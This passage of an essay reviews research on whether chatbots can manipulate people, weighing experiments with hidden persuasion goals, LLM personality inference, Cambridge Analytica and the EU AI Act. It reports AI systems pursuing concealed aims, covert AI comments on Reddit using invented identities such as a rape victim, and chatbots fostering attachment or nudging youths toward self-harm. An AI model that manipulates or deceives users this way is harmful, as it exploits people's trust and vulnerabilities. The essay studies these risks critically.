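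In the policy experiments, the model influenced people more than the cards did, both with and without the instruction to manipulate, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. This suggests that manipulative tactics were not what changed people's minds. The instruction did make the model better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements, but it made no detectable difference on most other outcomes. As in the work by Sabour and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden goal had much of its effect without any special tactics.

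Akbulut and colleagues also compared conversations that contained particular tactics with those that did not. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it raised doubts about the world around them or disparaged other people. The researchers did not correct these results for multiple tests. The model also chose when to use each tactic, so it may have tried fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, as human persuaders seem to have done with guilt in the Persuasion for Good conversations.

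The results also varied between countries. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a finding about British participants may not hold elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues did not give the model personality profiles and left highly personalised manipulation to future work. The two experiments support the claim that chatbots can manipulate people, but neither tested whether knowing a person's personality helps a chatbot manipulate them.

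### Guessing a personality from text

Sabour and colleagues gave their agents questionnaire scores, which a manipulator would rarely have. A chatbot would usually have to guess the user's traits from what they write, and premise 1 depends on how accurate that guess is.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate people's Big Five traits from their Facebook status updates. The estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average. Newer models and more text have not clearly improved on this. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) combined two models' estimates from two years of posts by 1,214 Italians. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness.

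Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models rate the personalities of 518 Americans from interviews about their recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. One model gave almost the same scores each time it was run, and a persuader could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

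The most favourable results come from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Participants recorded their stream of thought or kept daily video diaries, and the researchers averaged the scores from several of the seven models they tested. They report that the averaged scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least about as well as ratings by other people usually do. In the Norwegian study described at the beginning, the correlation between colleagues' ratings and self-ratings was 0.47. Shops and campaigns don't have diaries like these, but a chatbot that people confide in every evening might collect something similar.

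Some of the disagreement between guesses and questionnaires comes from measurement error in the questionnaires. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.74, a guess that correlates with its scores at 0.30 would correlate with the trait itself at about 0.35 (0.30/√0.74), which is still weak. A persuader also can't rely on selecting the guesses that a model gives with the most confidence. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

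### What a weak guess is worth

Suppose arguments A and B work equally well on average, and B's advantage over A is *bT* points for someone who is *T* standard deviations above average on a trait. A persuader who knows each person's *T* sends B to everyone above average and A to everyone else. If the trait follows a bell curve, this gains an average of 0.4*b* points per person compared with sending everyone the same argument.

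Now suppose the persuader has only a guess *G*, also in standard deviations, that correlates with the trait at *r*. Among people with a given guess, the average value of the trait is *rG*. If *r* is 0.3, for example, people guessed to be one standard deviation above the mean are on average only 0.3 above it. Choosing arguments by the guess therefore gains 0.4*br* points, which at this correlation is 30% of the gain from perfect knowledge.

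This is the best case, because the two arguments are equally good on average. In the first section's example with different winners, A led by 1 − 3*T* points, and perfect tailoring gained about 0.76 points per person over sending everyone A. If the persuader has only a guessed score *G* that correlates with *T* at 0.3, A's expected lead is 1 − 0.9*G*. The persuader should then send B only to people whose guessed score is above 1.11, about 13% of the population. The gain falls to 0.06 points per person, about 8% of the gain from perfect tailoring.

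A less careful persuader could harm their own cause. At a correlation of 0.3, the guess puts about 40% of people on the wrong side of the average. If the persuader in this example sent B to everyone with an above-average guess, the result would be 0.14 points worse than if everyone had received A.

The experiments with questionnaire scores have found modest gains at best, so a persuader who relies on guesses should expect even less.

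### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, made the best-known attempt to sell this kind of targeting. It obtained data that the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan had collected through a Facebook app with a personality questionnaire. The app took data from its users and their friends, which Facebook estimated affected up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, told audiences that the company could target voters by personality.

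The US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2019 that the company had deceived Facebook users through the app, which told them it would not collect their names or other identifying information. In October 2020, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office reported that the company had mostly used well-known techniques with widely available technology. It found signs that the company had exaggerated how much data it held and that some of its staff doubted that its analysis was reliable. It also found that the company had no significant involvement in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

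The regulators found serious misuse of personal data, but they were not investigating whether the targeting changed anyone's vote. A company that overstates its data may also overstate its influence. The scandal is therefore weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of personality targeting. It does show that people will try it and may break the rules to get the data.

### Why laboratory effects are hard to see in the world

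Chatbots have improved so much since then that the more pressing question is why their influence isn't more obvious. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, they were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, nevertheless places AI's real-world persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional. It defines persuasion broadly, including mass campaigns and building relationships, and gives more weight to the limited effects visible so far than to experiments in artificial settings, such as the donation experiment, where people were deciding about fractions of a pound.

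Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot about politics for several minutes, but a campaign has to find people who will do so voluntarily when most have other things to do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation moves opinions by ten points, one voter in 50 agrees to have one, and a fifth of the effect lasts until election day. Average opinion in the electorate would then move by 0.04 points (10 × 0.02 × 0.2), which no opinion poll could detect. The laboratory result could therefore be correct even though no effect was visible in the electorate.

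Simon cites estimates by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is real, but far smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

Experiments may also understate how persuasive AI can be, because ethical rules limit what researchers can test. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. In OpenAI's tests, where contractors only rated the quality of arguments, the same model had reached about the 78th percentile. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma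 counsellor.

That is manipulation by almost any definition, and the people subjected to it had not agreed to be in an experiment. But the two percentiles measure different things, since one is based on ratings and the other on people saying they had changed their minds. One of the obstacles Simon describes is also absent from the forum, because its users come looking for arguments.

The lack of visible effects is not very reassuring, because successful manipulation is designed to be hard to notice and few people are measuring it. A campaign that changed 0.1% of votes would leave no obvious trace.

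### Reasons to worry anyway

Messages with small effects can matter if enough people see them. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* argues that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than the persuasiveness of any one message. If chatbots talked to ten million voters and changed the votes of one in 200, they would change 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

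This is a good argument for worrying about persuasive AI, but it has little to do with personality. In the British political experiments, profiles added about a twentieth to the persuasive effect. If the same were true here, profiles would change 2,500 votes on top of the 50,000 that would change without them. The opposing campaign can also use chatbots, which would cancel some of the effect.

Long relationships with chatbots are a bigger gap in the evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach to a user's replies and change their views in steps too small to notice. The experiments described so far mostly lasted minutes, so they can't rule this out. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute reports that participants in studies that followed people over time sought more companionship from AI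 while enjoying it less, a pattern resembling addiction. Their attachment was strongest when the AI made moderate rather than extreme efforts to build a relationship.

These findings don't show that attached users follow harmful advice. But someone who returns every day already gives the chatbot their attention, which political campaigns struggle to get, and provides far more text from which to infer their personality.

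A manipulator may not need to know a target's personality. Someone who has just lost a job, fallen into debt or separated from a partner may be easy to exploit whether they are introverted or extraverted, and they may tell the chatbot about their situation themselves. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes, some of them clinical, from a single conversation. This case is weak evidence about the average user, but it suggests that some people reveal information more useful to a manipulator than their Big Five scores.

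The UK institute AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that widely available chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Such harm doesn't require a hidden aim or a profile of the user, since a chatbot could cause it unintentionally by going along with whatever a distressed teenager says.

Experiments are least informative about the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues had to exclude anyone with a current mental or physical illness, because deliberately manipulating such people would be unethical. Their results may therefore underestimate the effect on vulnerable users. Researchers could avoid manipulating anyone by studying records of real conversations, with users' consent, to check whether chatbots give worse advice to people in distress.

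### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, as well as systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August of that year breaking it has carried a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban covers these practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that covertly steers someone into buying an overpriced fitness tracker may therefore fall outside the ban, and so may the chatbot that tells anxious customers the truth about burglaries. High neuroticism is not a listed vulnerability, although a system that exploited it could still break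 the rule against manipulative techniques. A regulator would have to prove that the technique distorted people's decisions and that significant harm was likely, but not that the company knew anyone's personality.
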